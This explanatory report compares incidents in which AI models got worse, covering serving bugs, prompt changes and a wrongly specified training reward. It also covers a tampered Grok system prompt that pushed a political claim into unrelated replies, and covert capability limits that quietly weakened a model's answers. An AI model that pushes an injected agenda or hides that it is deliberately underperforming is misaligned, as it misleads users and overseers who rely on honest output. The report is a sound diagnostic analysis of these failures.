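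OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding assistant.

This was a wrong objective, and the reward was removed about four months after the first measurement. The repair could also have misled an investigator. Someone who saw the goblins increase after the personality had gone might have ruled it out as the cause, even though its effects had already passed into the next model's data.

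### Three serving faults in Claude

In August 2025, developers began sharing examples of poor answers and broken code from Anthropic's Claude models. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly replaced its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect |
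|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Worse replies, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| Faulty word selection | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 12 | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared |

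According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted starting on August 5, to servers set up for a version that could read much longer documents. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed requests across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. After one misrouted request, the rest of a user's conversation would probably go to the same wrong server, so one developer could keep getting poor responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing.

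The fault in word selection was harder to find. Before the software picks each token, it discards the unlikely ones. On Google's TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. If that token had a 95% probability and the next had 3%, the software would have to choose among tokens with probabilities of 3% or less.

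Anthropic's engineers had accidentally hidden this bug in December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. They removed the workaround on August 26, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 and rolled that model back only as a precaution, so the diagnosis for that model is a guess.

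Neither the objective nor the target had changed. Besides the bugs themselves, the best evidence for this is that the problem varied so much by platform. At its peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A flaw in how Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 would have been in the weights and so would have reached customers on every platform.

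Anthropic's tests missed these problems at first, partly, the company says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging would also have hidden them. Suppose misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.08 points. With 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour, it would fall by 1.6 points. A suite of 500 tests with a pass rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even that decline would be hard to tell from chance. A developer whose requests kept going to the wrong server would see the full 10-point decline.

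Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations, for privacy reasons, and no good way to match complaints with recent changes to the infrastructure. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the change in load balancing, but nobody immediately made the connection. According to the status notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), detailed reports from users helped isolate the bugs.

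Other problems overlapped with these three. Todd Underwood, who had helped write Google's earlier review of machine learning pipeline failures, was by then Anthropic's head of reliability. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes him as saying the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Users' complaints about that summer might therefore have had several unrelated causes.

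### Codex and the search for a single cause

Users of Codex began complaining in larger numbers around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI released the model GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's main product statistics showed no decline, but it gave a group of engineers a week to do nothing except propose possible causes and test them. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no single large fault. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex.)

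OpenAI's approach was close to a crossed comparison. The company moved its own staff to the setup customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. Its engineers tested versions of the Codex program from 0.40 onward, two months of changes to the prompts, and each type of hardware. They also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks around the description of its tools. They concluded that the line breaks did no harm.

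Some smaller faults were real. Older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may write had also made some replies change language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

People had also changed how they used Codex. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Codex writes a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and the team's tests confirmed that results get worse each time it happens in a session. Users were connecting more outside tools too. These are input shifts, and OpenAI had encouraged some of them by adding the features.

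So the diagnosis is small software faults combined with harder tasks, with no sign of a wrong objective. It is less certain than the diagnosis of the Claude bugs, because Tibo doesn't estimate what share of the complaints each cause explains. The investigators also used user retention as evidence of quality, but people may keep using a coding assistant that has got worse if switching is a nuisance.

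### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic made three changes that users experienced as a general decline in Claude Code. It dates them in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- **Reasoning effort:** from March 4 to April 7, the default setting for how long the model thinks was medium instead of high.
- **Lost reasoning:** from March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
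- **Length limit:** from April 16 to April 20, the system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and, unless a task needed more, at most 100 in a final reply.

Anthropic announced the effort setting in a message inside the product and gave its reasons. It doesn't report announcing the other two changes. The update that caused the lost reasoning was deliberate, but the bug in it wasn't, so Anthropic could at most have told users about the update, not the bug.

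Anthropic says customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, which suggests that the cause was in the product rather than the model weights. None of the three changes was in force between April 10 and April 16, so they can't explain a complaint about work done that week unless the user hadn't yet installed the version of Claude Code with the fix.

Claude lost its earlier reasoning because of a change meant to save time and money. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic intended to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest piece. Claude continued working without a record of why it had acted as it did. It seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Users' allowances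 also ran out faster, probably because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have kept in a cache.

The bug got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

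Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks and seen no regressions. During the investigation, its engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they removed the limit immediately. This is good evidence about the cause, because the two prompts differed in a known way. The size of the effect on ordinary work is less clear, because the drop appeared in one test among several and Anthropic says the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

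### Was the effort default a wrong objective?

Anthropic lowered the effort setting because users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss of quality when it made the change, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

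The decision depended on how much users mind waiting. Suppose high effort solves 80% of tasks in 10 minutes each and medium effort solves 77% in 6. If each minute of waiting is as bad as losing 1 percentage point of success, medium effort scores 71 and high effort 70. If it is only half as bad, high effort scores 75 and medium effort 74. A coding test can measure the success rates, but not how much users mind waiting.

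If users had always cared more about quality than speed, Anthropic chose the setting using a wrong objective. This seems the most likely diagnosis, because complaints began soon after the change, leaving little time for users' preferences to drift. The error was in how Anthropic weighed quality against speed when it chose a default, so changing the setting back was enough to fix it without retraining the model.

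The evidence isn't strong, however. Complaints come from unhappy customers, and most users kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change. They may have been satisfied with it or never looked at it. Anthropic could have found out more by randomly assigning new users one default or the other and asking them a month later whether they were happy with the work.

### Grok's system prompt

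For several hours on Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

xAI soon said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the person had got around its review process for such changes, and that it had reversed the edit. It had explained an earlier incident in February in the same way, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

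The symptoms fit xAI's explanation. A changed prompt would explain why one subject appeared in answers about baseball, and why the problem began before dawn and ended within hours. A drift in what users wanted wouldn't start and stop that quickly, and a flaw in training wouldn't normally push one subject into unrelated answers. Whether anybody had authorized the edit matters for judging xAI, but it doesn't change the technical diagnosis.

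The explanation may not cover everything Grok said that week. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder noted that xAI hadn't said whether the same edit was responsible. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. This would let outsiders look for suspicious instructions, provided xAI actually uses the published prompt.

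### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. Readers soon found a paragraph in it, quoted by Willison (2026), about measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train large models. Users would get a weaker answer without warning. Anthropic did tell users when it passed their requests for restricted help with cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

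Anthropic expected its hidden capability limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized and decided to make the limits visible. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic announced on June 11 that it would openly send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 starting that week.

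The cause was clear from the start because Anthropic had documented it before anyone complained. Nothing had drifted or broken. The limits worked as Anthropic intended, but they made the model worse for a researcher who wanted its help. Whether the objective was wrong therefore depends on whose intended outcome counts. The repair kept the limits in place and changed only whether people could see them.

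Even visible limits of this kind make outside tests harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Suppose Fable 5 solves 80% of a set of problems, Opus 4.8 solves 60%, and a tenth of the prompts go to Opus. The measured score would be 78%. If Anthropic then made its filter less sensitive, the score could rise to 80% without any change to either model.

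### Reports without a settled cause

In July 2026 some users suspected that OpenAI had reduced how much GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned before answering. OpenAI's public statements support only part of this suspicion. Willison (2026) reproduces a July 12 post in which Sottiaux announced changes that would make the model "more efficient across the board" and use less of people's allowances. Less reasoning would have that effect, but so would several other changes, and the post doesn't mention the reasoning setting.

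Codex users also compared the settings their software received before and after July 13, and found that the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, had shrunk from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens. This makes Codex summarize its work sooner, so it may lose details, which users could easily mistake for weaker reasoning. OpenAI did change the configuration that month, but the evidence doesn't show that it lowered the reasoning setting.

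On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three of its API services. In the opening notice, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. Customers can compare the incident date with the dates of their own failures, but they can't diagnose the cause from the notice.

### Comparing the incidents

The table lists the Claude Code changes separately because they had different causes. "Time to fix" runs from the start of each change, except in the goblin case, where it runs from OpenAI's first measurement.

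| Incident | Time to fix | Did the company tell users about the change? | Main evidence for the cause | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days | Not prominently | New reward added in the update; conflict with the Model Spec | Wrong objective, made more harmful by an input shift |
| Grok, May 2025 | Hours | No | xAI's statement; sudden, off-topic replies | Edited system prompt |
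| Claude, August and September 2025 | 8 to 30 days | No | Bugs found in the software; differences between platforms | Serving faults |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Over 6 weeks, with some fixes still to come | Not the faults | Tests across versions and hardware | Small faults and an input shift |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | About 4 months to remove the reward | No | Reward scores for outputs from the same task | Wrong objective |
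| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Yes | Internal tests and users' complaints | Probably a wrong objective in choosing the default |
| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | No notice reported | Bug found in the code | Software fault |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | No notice reported | 3% drop in a test of the prompt | Harmful prompt change |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Days, to make the limits visible | Only in the system card | Anthropic's own description | Deliberate limit |

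None of these incidents was caused mainly by a drifting target, but the table can't show how common each cause is. Most of the incidents came to light because many people noticed a change within days or weeks. If people's wishes moved slowly away from what a model was trained to do, complaints might not rise suddenly, and the company might have nothing to investigate. Companies also choose which investigations to publish.

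Nearly all the evidence about causes comes from the companies that made the changes. Users could confirm the symptoms and roughly when they began, but they couldn't inspect the rewards in GPT-4o's training or count Anthropic's misrouted requests. Often only the company knows the exact start date, which is needed to measure how long a fix took. A company may also prefer to describe a decision as an accident, or to stop investigating once it has an explanation that satisfies its customers.

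Some company statements deserve more trust because they embarrassed the company. OpenAI admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed faults that its customers noticed. Anthropic's assurance that it never reduces quality because of demand serves its own interest and is harder to check. Outsiders could test whether Claude's replies get worse at busy times, but if the replies did, outsiders would still need Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company had intended it.
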